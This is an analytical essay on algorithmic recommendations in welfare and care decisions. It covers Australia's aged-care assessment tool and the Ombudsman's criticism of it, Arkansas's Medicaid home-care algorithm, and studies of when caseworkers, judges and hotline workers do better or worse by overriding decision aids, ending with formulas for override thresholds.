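When designers take over a choice from operators, the case for trusting the designers depends heavily on how they tested their work. The department's main evidence is a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department told staff that the algorithm used these data to allocate funding consistently according to clinical need.

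Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data for the department and reached a more limited conclusion. It mainly considered whether the data were suitable for building a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments, possibly with a person still making the final decision. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to do without that person. It advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. The department could have used that period to compare the algorithm's levels with those assessors would have chosen, and to examine the cases where they differed most.

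The trial collected little information about some conditions. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for taking them. That is at most about 660 people for each scale, and even fewer would have had an unusual combination of conditions. Assessors also made little use of the cognition tests until the department reminded them partway through. These gaps weaken the case for binding such applicants to the final algorithm's result, though they do not prove that it treats them badly.

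Even a large and complete set of assessments would not show whether people who receive level 4 funding are safe and well on it, though it could show how needs vary among applicants. The article in the Hindustan Times argues that designers should first record what care people need, then check whether the services they receive produce good outcomes. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The article also argues that the errors of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. They can, but they can also partly cancel out, so only a comparison with what happened to people would show how accurate the result is.

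The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the results. But he concluded that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. In his view, a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent.

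Several of the Ombudsman's findings concern choices that designers made out of public view. He found that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce a result, and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The official who wrote the October 2025 email had said that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine the algorithm if they were given it. The two statements are compatible, because a formula can be simple enough for an expert to check and still be unclear to an applicant who has never seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

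He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which an automated system wrongly calculated welfare debts. The commission wanted agencies to publish their algorithms and business rules, explain automated decisions in plain language and let people seek a review. It also recommended that a body monitor and audit such decisions.

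The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or establish how often it gave people the wrong level. His report therefore supports the case for a clinical evaluation and better safeguards, but it does not show whether assessors would have chosen better levels.

The department defended itself by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, summarising a report in The Guardian, adds that he found no meaningful consultation on the current version. The data may well have improved the questions and weights, but they do not show how the finished system performs when nobody can depart from its recommendations.

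The department also argues that funds are limited and that a standard method shares them out consistently and fairly. This argument has force, since extra funding for applicants with sympathetic assessors would leave less for others. But a binding formula only guarantees the same result for the same answers, and two assessors may still record different answers for equally frail people.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

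The US state of Arkansas had already shown what can happen when the designers are wrong and front-line staff cannot correct them. Its Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to assess each person and recommend a number of hours using their own judgement. In 2016 the state began to set the hours by algorithm. Nurses still visited and asked the questions, but the answers now placed each person in a category with a fixed number of hours.

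Colin Lecher described the consequences in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of care a week. After the change her allocation fell to 32, although her condition had not improved. The algorithm used about 60 symptoms and other facts, and a small difference in the score for a few of them could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

Some of the cuts came from mistakes in the software. Litigation revealed that the version in use did not properly account for diabetes, and that an error in how it handled cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The coding error harmed people across the state, whereas a nurse who misjudged cerebral palsy would have harmed only the people she visited. A nurse who could see that the hours made no sense had no power to change them.

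Arkansas had a reason for the change, since nurses could make different recommendations for similar people. But it removed the nurses' judgement before anyone had found errors in the algorithm that a comparison with that judgement might have exposed. Clients had to go to court, where a judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of it. The decision was not based on how many hours Dobbs needed.

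### Judgement in the answers

The nurses in Arkansas still decided what to record, and so do assessors in Australia. At a hearing on the tool, Senator David Pocock asked what human assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it did not take their qualitative observations into account. The answer, as summarised by The Medical Republic, was that they were there to run the tool. The department's briefing for staff describes a larger role, in which assessors use clinical judgement to complete the questionnaire, choose suitable instruments and make sure the support plan reflects the person's needs. They also help decide which services go into the plan, within the funding set by the algorithm.

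This judgement can greatly affect the result, as the choice of day did for Ruth. An assessor who asks the right follow-up question may do more for an applicant than an operator with the power to override. But if the questionnaire has no place for what she learns, she can't use it to help the applicant, however accurately she records the other answers.

Staff who must follow a recommendation may be tempted to record answers inaccurately. In November 2014, Ontario, Canada, introduced the Social Assistance Management System (SAMS) to run its welfare and disability benefits. The software had serious defects, and Ontario's Auditor General reported in 2015 that it had produced about C$140 million in incorrect benefit calculations, including overpayments and underpayments. Caseworkers could not simply ignore SAMS, because it issued the payments.

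In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that the software used in Ontario's main welfare programme, SAMS, had moved caseworkers' discretion without removing it. Staff who knew what a person should receive looked for ways to enter the case so that SAMS would produce that result. Some workarounds corrected plain faults in the software, while others reflected the caseworker's own view of what the rules required. A supervisor could not easily tell the two apart from the payment record alone.

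A workaround of this kind can help a claimant immediately, and where the software is broken it may be the only way to pay her what the law provides. But it has serious drawbacks as a method of handling exceptional claims. It depends on an assessor who knows the system well and is willing to take a risk, so a claimant whose assessor is scrupulous or inexperienced gets no such help. An assessor can use the same technique to reduce an award. The workaround also leaves a false record. If Ruth's assessor records a flare as her everyday condition, the next reviewer may find her dressed and cooking and think she has recovered. Designers who later use the records to improve the formula will rely on false information and see no sign that the question needs changing.

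An override with a stated reason avoids most of this, because it leaves the original answers intact and lets other people examine the reason. Australia's monitoring instead gives assessors an incentive to adjust the answers, because managers at the department can see when an assessor presses the override button but will find it much harder to notice when she chooses the more severe of two defensible answers. There is no good evidence of how often Australian assessors do this, and most may never do it. Still, when a recommendation is binding, some staff who want a different result will probably feel pressure to change the answers.

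Publishing the formula makes the problem harder to manage, because assessors can see which answer will raise a person to the next level. But applicants need to know how their answers produce a result before they can challenge it effectively, and outside experts need the equations to check them. Keeping the formula secret would be a poor remedy, since experienced staff can learn the patterns anyway and applicants still wouldn't know how their results were produced. Checking samples of assessments against medical evidence would more directly address the pressure to adjust answers.

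### Reviewers who apply the same formula

An older person who disagrees with her classification has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. A delegate who finds an error in an assessment can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. According to the Hindustan Times, about 800 people had sought a review since the new system began, but many applicants do not know which answers led to their result.

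Review works best when the assessor got a fact wrong. If she recorded that a man could shower alone and his doctor's letter shows that he cannot, a reviewer can change the answer and run the calculation again. The Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers had varied or set aside more decisions than they had affirmed, which suggests that review changes results for some people.

Someone whose answers are accurate is in a weaker position. Unless legislation provides more, a reviewer normally has only the powers of the official who made the original decision. If section 78 and the Rules bind the delegate to the classification criteria, they will ordinarily bind the reviewer too. In Ruth's case, a reviewer with only the operator's powers could correct the ratings but could not award care on the ground that a scale from 0 to 2 cannot describe her illness. Making the recommendation binding would then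 have removed discretion from both the original decision and the review.

The government has begun to add further routes. In July 2026 it announced a procedure that lets assessors refer results to the department if they think they are wrong. According to the headline of SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026), this concession failed to quell critics' anger. On 16 October the government announced a new, closer review for certain decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. That route will restore some discretion if its officials have legal power to depart from the calculated level. If they can only check the answers and repeat the calculation, people with accurate but unusual assessments will gain little.

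The Ombudsman doubted that the referral procedure was sufficient. He recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases.

One approach gives the discretion to delegates and the other gives it to a central team. A delegate with the power to override can act on a recent assessment before the applicant receives a decision, and the applicant does not have to know that anything is wrong. But many delegates across many organisations would have this power, and they might use it differently. A central team would see unusual cases from the whole country and could treat them more consistently. However, it can help only the people whom assessors refer, and referral takes time that a person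 with a progressive illness may not have. The difference between the approaches would be smaller if the department handled these cases quickly and allowed every assessor to refer them.

Pressure for the broader power has come from several sources. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for the power to be restored. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed a bill to restore the power and that the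 government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

In an interim report in November 2026, the Senate committee examining Support at Home recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards services (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). According to HeadTopics, the committee made 19 recommendations and wanted the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimated need. The committee's recommendation adds political support to the Ombudsman's, but clinical testing is still needed to establish how often underassessment occurs.

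Ministers have acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right", according to Orange City Life. They have commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and expect to publish and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The exceptional-circumstances route will therefore probably open before the government knows how often the ordinary calculation is wrong. If the review finds a common error, such as too little weight for dementia, changing the formula would help far more people than asking assessors to refer cases one at a time.

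### The planned disability budgets

Australia plans to use a related method in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's support needs. The agency that runs the scheme says the change would make planning simpler and more consistent, and reduce the need for people to collect their own medical reports. Agency staff would approve each budget but reportedly could not amend it, and could only seek a new assessment if they thought it was wrong.

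That power to send a case back is useful when the first assessor missed something. For example, if she did not learn that a man has seizures at night, and the questionnaire asks about them, a second assessment can record them and produce a larger budget. But if she recorded the seizures and the method gives them too little weight, another accurate assessment will produce the same budget. The official would then have to approve an amount she believes is wrong or keep the man waiting.

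Waiting can itself be harmful. In Australian aged care, people outside hospital waited an average of 53.5 days for an assessment as of October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The disability scheme may be faster or slower, but any repeat assessment takes up an appointment that another applicant could have used. It also puts the second assessor in an awkward position, because she knows that a colleague considered the first budget too low, and she can raise it only by giving different answers.

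## When staff may override the recommendation

If the recommendation on Ruth's claim is advisory, an operator who reads about her flares can approve the claim despite her score of 2. But he can also refuse a claimant who scores 7, or approve one who merely writes a good letter. The value of letting staff override recommendations therefore depends on how often they are right when they do.

Researchers have studied overrides of recommendations in employment services, homelessness services, bail courts and child protection. The employment and homelessness studies are the closest to benefits decisions, because staff there allocate limited public help. Bail judges and child-protection workers decide whether the state should detain or investigate someone. None of the studies covers claims for disability benefit, home care or insurance.

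### The Swedish employment service

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines how caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service used a decision aid. The service puts some job seekers on programmes, ranging from coaching and CV writing to vocational training, and leaves the rest to look for work on their own. The aid uses 26 facts, such as age, education, desired occupation and the local unemployment rate, to predict whether a person will find work without help within six months. It recommends a programme for people whose score falls below a cut-off. Caseworkers see the recommended category but not the score. They then meet the job seeker remotely, ask 11 standard questions and decide.

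The service strongly advised staff not to override a recommendation of job-search assistance, and a committee had to approve any override that moved a person into that assistance. Even so, staff overrode the aid's choice between a programme and independent search in 13.5 per cent of cases on average.

Job seekers book a free time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, and the service does not allocate caseworkers to slots systematically. Each caseworker therefore meets a similar mix of people. These caseworkers do not provide the coaching or check whether people are applying for jobs, so if one caseworker's job seekers do better than another's, the assignment decisions are the most likely cause. Rambjer's main sample contains 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022.

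### Outcomes that nobody observes

To compare the caseworkers with the aid, Rambjer needed to know what would have happened if they had always followed it. But if a caseworker sends a woman on a programme when the aid would have left her to search alone, nobody can observe whether she would have found work by herself. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem, known as selective labels, when they studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, because only defendants whom a judge releases can commit a crime before trial.

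Poor overrides can look good when outcomes are known for only some claims, a problem called selective labels. The table below shows six invented home-care claims. The authority finds out whether a claimant needed care only if it approves the claim.

| Claimant | Recommendation | Operator's decision | Needs care? | Does the authority find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | Approve | Yes | Yes |
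| B | Refuse | Approve (override) | Yes | Yes |
| C | Approve | Refuse (override) | Yes | No |
| D | Approve | Refuse (override) | Yes | No |
| E | Refuse | Refuse | No | No |
| Ruth | Refuse | Refuse | Yes | No |

The authority would conclude from A and B alone that the operator is always right and the aid is right half the time. But across all six claims, the aid is right four times and the operator three times, and two of the operator's three overrides are wrong. The authority also never learns about Ruth's claim, which both the aid and the operator got wrong.

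Rambjer dealt with the problem using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. It compares caseworkers who leave different shares of people to search alone. For example, the aid might leave all job seekers who score above a certain level to search alone. If some caseworkers leave 80 per cent of this group to search alone, 60 per cent of those people might find work. If others leave 90 per cent, 58 per cent might find work. Extending this trend to a caseworker who leaves everyone in the group to search alone gives an estimate that 56 per cent would find work if staff followed the aid. Repeating the calculation at other score levels shows how the aid would have performed at any given rate of assignment.

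The estimate is sound only if caseworkers meet similar people and the line continues beyond the observed rates. In Sweden those rates ran from 71 to 97 per cent, so Rambjer did not have to extend the line far.

### Results of the Swedish overrides

Rambjer first measured how well caseworkers directed programmes to the people with the greatest need. She calculated how many of the people they left to search alone found full-time work within six months. If two caseworkers leave the same proportion to search alone, the one whose searchers find work more often has better reserved programme places for people who could not manage without them.

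On this measure, the overrides lowered the employment rate by 1.3 percentage points compared with following the aid. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the aid. Most did better than random allocation, but the average gain was only 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for the aid.

The caseworkers did worse than a fairly weak aid. According to the employment service, the aid classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. The service updated it in April 2023 because of its poor performance. Managers had also made it less accurate by applying cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment. The original score would have beaten random allocation by 2.8 points, and the cut-offs reduced that advantage by about a point, nearly as much as the overrides did. The managers may have accepted this loss to favour people who had been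 out of work for a long time. Only 4.8 per cent of caseworkers did better than the original score.

Some kinds of override worked much better than others. Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they departed from a recommendation of job-search assistance, and Rambjer checked what happened to the people they left to search alone instead. She compared them with the 55.6 per cent who would have found work under random assignment:

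- When the reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job, the employment rate was 23.5 points higher (1,164 people).
- When the caseworker judged that the person had a high chance of finding work, it was 6.8 points higher (502 people).
- When the person had declined the programme, it was 32 points lower (195 people).

The comparison is rough because people the aid recommends for job-search assistance have usually been unemployed longer than the average job seeker. But the pattern fits Meehl's broken-leg example. A caseworker can verify that someone is starting a job next month, the aid's data do not include this fact, and it clearly affects the outcome. Caseworkers' general judgements that someone would do well were also better than chance, though by much less. When caseworkers gave way to a reluctant job seeker, that person often went without help and then stayed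 unemployed.

### Predicting need and predicting benefit

A caseworker might override the aid because he wants to give programme places to the people who will gain most from them, while the aid predicts who will struggle without help. Suppose Anna has a 10 per cent chance of finding work alone and a 15 per cent chance with coaching, while Bo's chances are 40 and 65 per cent. Anna's need is greater, so the aid would put her first even if all its predictions were perfect, but coaching would add only 5 percentage points to her chances and 25 to Bo's.

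Rambjer represents the value of giving someone a place as α(1 − y) + (1 − α)g, where y is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, g is how much the programme would raise that chance, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that policymakers put on need. For Anna the value is 0.9α + 0.05(1 − α), and for Bo it is 0.6α + 0.25(1 − α). These are equal when α is 0.4, so Anna should get the place if policymakers give need more weight than that, and Bo should if they give it less.

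Ranking people by need gives the right answer for every weight only if the gain from the programme falls steadily as a person's chances without it rise. Rambjer argues that bail meets the equivalent condition because detention prevents pretrial misconduct, and so prevents the most among defendants most likely to commit it. The condition need not hold for coaching or home care. A man who can do very little for himself but lives with a capable wife may gain less from a carer's visit than Ruth would during a flare.

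If Swedish caseworkers were passing over people like Anna for people like Bo, total employment should have risen. To test this, Rambjer compared job seekers who happened to meet a caseworker who often overrode recommendations with those whose caseworker rarely did. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate reduced full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although earnings over both periods were about 3 per cent lower.

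So if the caseworkers were trying to identify the people who would gain most, they do not seem to have succeeded. But vocational training may take more than a year to show benefits, and Rambjer could not follow people long enough to rule this out. Her estimates were also too imprecise to show whether the harm came from overrides that gave people a programme or from those that withheld one, so they offer little guidance to an authority that wants to allow overrides in only one direction.

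The overrides made access to programmes more equal between immigrants and natives. The aid recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of natives, a wider gap than Rambjer thought their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned programmes to 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of natives. The overrides reduced employment among natives and had no measurable effect on employment among immigrants.

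The caseworkers who did better than the aid on the needs measure overrode it less often than the others did. Their experience and pay were similar to the others', so the service could not have identified them by seniority.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues found a similar division among judges in an American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts the risk of misconduct and recommends release or detention, and the judge may override it. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

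Angelova and colleagues report what they call suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* examines overreaction by comparing judges' release rates before and after an unrelated violent felony case. A judge who has recently dealt with a shocking crime may become stricter with the next defendant, although the earlier crime has no bearing on that person's risk.

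In another study, a single judge predicted reoffending more accurately than the algorithm would have alone. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that researchers examined the judge's hearings over 30 months from mid-2017 and the defendants' arrests for up to two years afterwards. The judge overrode slightly more than 30 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations. The judge's decisions were about equally accurate with and without the algorithm's help.

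Greiner, a Harvard law professor who worked on the study, thought the algorithm was too harsh and predicted too much misconduct. If so, a judge could have made better decisions than the algorithm by being more lenient to everyone, without noticing anything special about a particular defendant. An agency whose staff often and successfully override the aid in one direction should therefore check whether the aid's threshold is wrong.

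### A faulty score at a child-protection hotline

Stronger evidence for overrides comes from a child-protection hotline where the aid's scores were sometimes plainly wrong. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

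The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so a family's past contact with public services could be left out of the calculation. Most scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen.

Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right, because after investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's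 approval to close, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the records with a stronger method in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title. They compared reports with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of investigation were about 70 per cent higher when the displayed score was too low. If workers had simply followed the display, the odds should have been lower. But the fault did not affect families at random, and those with scores that were too low appear to have been at greater risk than even their correct scores indicated. The comparison therefore shows that workers did not follow the display blindly, but it cannot measure exactly how much of the error they corrected.

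In the later analysis, when the tool mistakenly required a supervisor's approval to override it, workers tended to investigate more often than for similar reports, and these investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such reports, so this is only weak evidence that making overrides harder can lead staff to follow an error. Elsewhere, workers' judgement narrowed the gap between investigation rates for reports about black children and other children to 9 percentage points. The gap would have been 15 points if the tool alone had chosen the same number of reports.

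Hotline workers were well placed to notice a bad score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. Many had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. Staff who see only a score, or who have never decided a claim without the aid, may not do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered. They also point out that the tool showed workers none of the facts behind the score. Showing those facts might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from opening the original records.

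A field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?* (2025), also supports combining staff and software. Workers had access to an algorithm's predictions for some reports, chosen at random. Fewer children later needed hospital treatment for injuries when workers had this access. Rambjer cites the experiment as a case in which collaboration improved outcomes. However, workers kept their discretion in both groups, so the experiment compares staff with and without an aid. It does not show whether staff should follow the aid more or less often.

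### Homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, reached a more favourable view of caseworkers' ability to recognise who would benefit from help. They studied homelessness services in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014, before the services adopted a scoring formula, so the caseworkers had no recommendation to override. As in their later study of the same services, they used a short decision tree to infer the caseworkers' usual rules and counted departures from those rules as discretion. Caseworkers departed from the rules for 3,065 of 12,546 households, nearly a quarter.

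The analysis focused on emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is more intensive and generally does more to prevent a return to homelessness. Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households for which the tree had predicted a shelter place. According to a statistical model of who returns to homelessness, these households gained more from the change than randomly chosen households in the same position would have. Another 749 households went to a shelter although the tree had predicted transitional housing, and their estimated loss was about the same as for a random selection. In both directions, caseworkers mostly made exceptions for less vulnerable households.

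These gains are estimates, since nobody could observe how the same household would have fared in the other service. If caseworkers tended to give transitional housing to people with a supportive relative, and the records did not include the relative, the model's estimate of the gain from housing might include the effect of the relative's help.

The caseworkers' exceptions were also quite predictable from facts already in the file. Given one household that received emergency shelter and one that did not, the short decision tree ranked the sheltered household higher about 76 per cent of the time, while a more complex model using the same records did so about 95 per cent of the time. An agency could build these patterns into a better rule, but staff would still need discretion to act on facts that the file does not contain.

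### How a recommendation shifts blame

Staff may follow a recommendation because it is safer for them, as well as because they believe it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies this in Kentucky, where bail judges already received a score that predicted each defendant's risk. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation to be lenient, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. The predictions stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score.

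Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, although the judges had learned nothing new about how dangerous the defendants were. For example, judges who would have been lenient towards 50 out of 100 such defendants would instead be lenient towards 65 to 70.

Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation instead of having to defend the decision alone. In her slides on the study, Albright says that lenient recommendations provide "cover". Her results are consistent with this explanation but do not show the judges' motives directly. Some judges may have taken the recommendation as guidance on how much risk the state was prepared to accept.

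*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a similar effect, in which a decision-maker treats the recommendation as the default and is reluctant to depart from it. Suppose that, without a recommendation, Ruth's operator would expect 5 units of blame for wrongly approving a claim and 5 for wrongly refusing one. He would then approve whenever he thought a claim was more likely than not to be valid. Now suppose the aid recommends refusal. A wrong approval would bring 8 units, because he ignored the aid, and a wrong refusal only 2, because he followed it. If p is the probability that the claim is valid, he expects less blame from approving only when 8(1 − p) is less than 2p, which means p must be above 80 per cent. If he were 70 per cent sure that Ruth needed care, he would still refuse her, even though he disagreed with the aid.

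In benefits work, wrongful refusals are less likely to come to light than wrongful approvals, an instance of the selective labels problem. Operators may therefore expect little blame for refusing, even before they can cite the aid as an excuse. Because they may follow the aid to avoid blame, a high rate of agreement with it is weak evidence that they think it is right.

The effect can help claimants too. In Kentucky the recommendations made judges more willing to be lenient, because following a lenient recommendation protected them from blame. An operator who hesitates to approve an unusual claim might be more willing to approve it if the authority had told him in its guidance to consider an exception for fluctuating illness.

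### Average results and exceptional claims

The Swedish and bail results cover overrides in general, and exceptional claims are probably a small part of them. Swedish caseworkers overrode about one recommendation in seven, far too many for every case to have involved a rare circumstance that the aid could not foresee.

Overrides can do harm on average even when a few of them are very valuable. Suppose operators decide 1,000 claims and override 135 recommendations. In ten of these they have discovered something like Ruth's flares, and each override does 10 units of good. Each of the other 125 does 1 unit of harm. The overrides together do 25 units of net harm, so a researcher would be correct to report that they make matters worse on average. But if the authority then banned overrides, it would lose 100 units of good in the ten cases that most needed a person's attention. None of these studies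 separates the two kinds of override well enough to provide real numbers for this example.

The Swedish study also left out many of the people who were most likely to be exceptional. Rambjer had to exclude local offices because they did not assign job seekers to caseworkers at random. Those offices serve people who need an interpreter or have no electronic identification, and who generally have poorer job prospects. She also excluded young people and people the service sent to special programmes after long-term unemployment. These exclusions made her comparison more reliable for ordinary job seekers, but they limit what an agency can learn from it about unusual ones.

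Some evidence suggests that staff do better when they have a specific fact that the aid lacks. Caseworkers in Sweden were usually right about people who had a job to go to, the best bail judges made more use of relevant private information, and hotline workers could see family histories that the faulty score had missed. But staff are not necessarily at their best with rare claims. An operator who sees one case of inflammatory arthritis a year gets little practice in judging how it affects people, and if he refuses the claim, he probably never learns whether he was right.

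Benefits decisions also depend less on forecasts than bail and job placement decisions do. A bail judge has to forecast what a defendant will do, and a Swedish caseworker whether someone will find work. Ruth's operator mainly has to establish whether she can wash, dress and cook, and a hospital letter and a call to her daughter can help him do that. Evidence that people forecast badly is not a strong reason to stop him from acting on those facts. It is more relevant when he decides how many hours of care would keep Ruth safe, or whether she will manage without any, because those decisions require a forecast.

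## Writing the override rule and the exception route

If an authority wants its operators to act on a hospital letter but not on a claimant's persistence, it needs a rule that distinguishes the two. The rule has to state how binding the AI's recommendation is and which facts justify departing from it. It also has to give operators a route for claims they cannot settle themselves.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, describe forms of human involvement in American public benefits, from yes-or-no approval to more interactive use of the software. They note that existing studies give no concrete answers about which techniques suit benefits. An authority therefore has to choose by considering the resources each arrangement needs and how it tends to go wrong.

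### From information to binding output

The arrangements below run from the least force to the most.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only: the aid shows facts or a score and recommends nothing | The operator | Full working time on every claim | Operators decide similar claims differently, or treat a low score as a refusal |
| Default: the recommendation takes effect unless the operator changes it | The operator, if he looks | Seconds per claim | Operators let wrong recommendations through |
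| Override with recorded reasons | The operator | A few minutes per override | Operators write stock phrases, or agree with the aid to avoid writing |
| Override with a supervisor's approval | The supervisor, once the operator asks | Two people's time, and some delay | Operators stop asking |
| Escalation to a specialist | A specialist or a panel | A longer delay and a trained team | Nobody refers the claim, or the specialist has no power to change the result |
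| Binding recommendation with later review | The designers in advance, then a reviewer if the claimant asks | Little for the agency at first, but the claimant waits without help | Claimants do not ask, or the reviewer has to apply the same formula |

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* points out that people can read a recommendation into a risk score. If every operator knows that the pass mark is 5, a score of 2 works as a refusal even without the word "refuse" on the screen. To make the aid information-only, Ruth's authority would have to hide the total and show the five ratings beside the assessor's notes, but it would then lose much of the consistency it wanted from a points rule.

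A default takes little effort to administer because it relies on the operator to notice bad recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors are less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If claims staff behave the same way, a default will protect claimants least when the aid is most inaccurate.

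When the authority asks for reasons only from operators who override, agreeing becomes the quicker choice. The authority can narrow this gap by also asking for a sentence of explanation from any operator who accepts a refusal despite contrary evidence in the notes. A supervisor's approval adds a second opinion, but the supervisor usually knows the claim only from the operator's account. A specialist is more useful when the doubt is about something like how often inflammatory arthritis flares, but only if she can change the result. Whether specialists could do so under Australia's planned exceptional-circumstances route remains uncertain.

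Later review reaches only the people who request it and don't withdraw. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that by early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests for review involving the Australian aged-care tool. Applicants had withdrawn 215 of them and another 102 had no legal standing, so more than half ended without a ruling on whether the result was right. Some applicants may have withdrawn because a new assessment had already solved the problem.

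An authority can use different arrangements for different claims. It could let operators override the aid on grounds named in the rule, provided they give reasons, and send other unusual claims to a specialist. It can also change how often the aid makes a recommendation. In the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, the best design makes less use of whichever recommendation people are most reluctant to overrule, and sometimes gives none when the software is unsure. Operators who receive no recommendation can use what they know without having to overrule one.

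Ruth's authority might therefore recommend refusal only for totals of 0 to 2 and make no recommendation for 3 and 4. That would not help Ruth, whose total of 2 is far from the borderline. To catch claims like hers, the authority would need to add a question about whether the claimant's needs vary and withhold the recommendation whenever the answer is yes.

### The chance of being right that justifies an override

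Suppose the aid recommends refusal. Let p be the chance that the claim deserves approval, L the cost of a wrongful refusal and M the cost of a wrongful approval. If the operator refuses, the expected cost is pL. If he approves, it is (1 − p)M. He should override the refusal when

pL > (1 − p)M.

Adding pM to both sides gives p(L + M) > M, so he should override when

p > M/(L + M).

Suppose leaving someone without the care she needs (L = 4) is four times as bad as paying for care that someone does not need (M = 1). The threshold for approval is then 1/5, or 20 per cent. An operator who thinks a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being deserved should approve it, even though he thinks it is probably undeserved. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. How bad each mistake is also depends on the claimant. For someone who lives alone and could fall during a flare,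 L might be 9, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent. Policymakers should set these values, because operators who each choose their own will treat the same evidence differently.

Now suppose every override needs a supervisor's approval, and the staff time and delay add a loss of 0.5 whether or not the override is right. The operator should then override only when pL exceeds (1 − p)M + 0.5. With the same values of L and M, 5p must exceed 1.5, so the threshold rises to 0.3.

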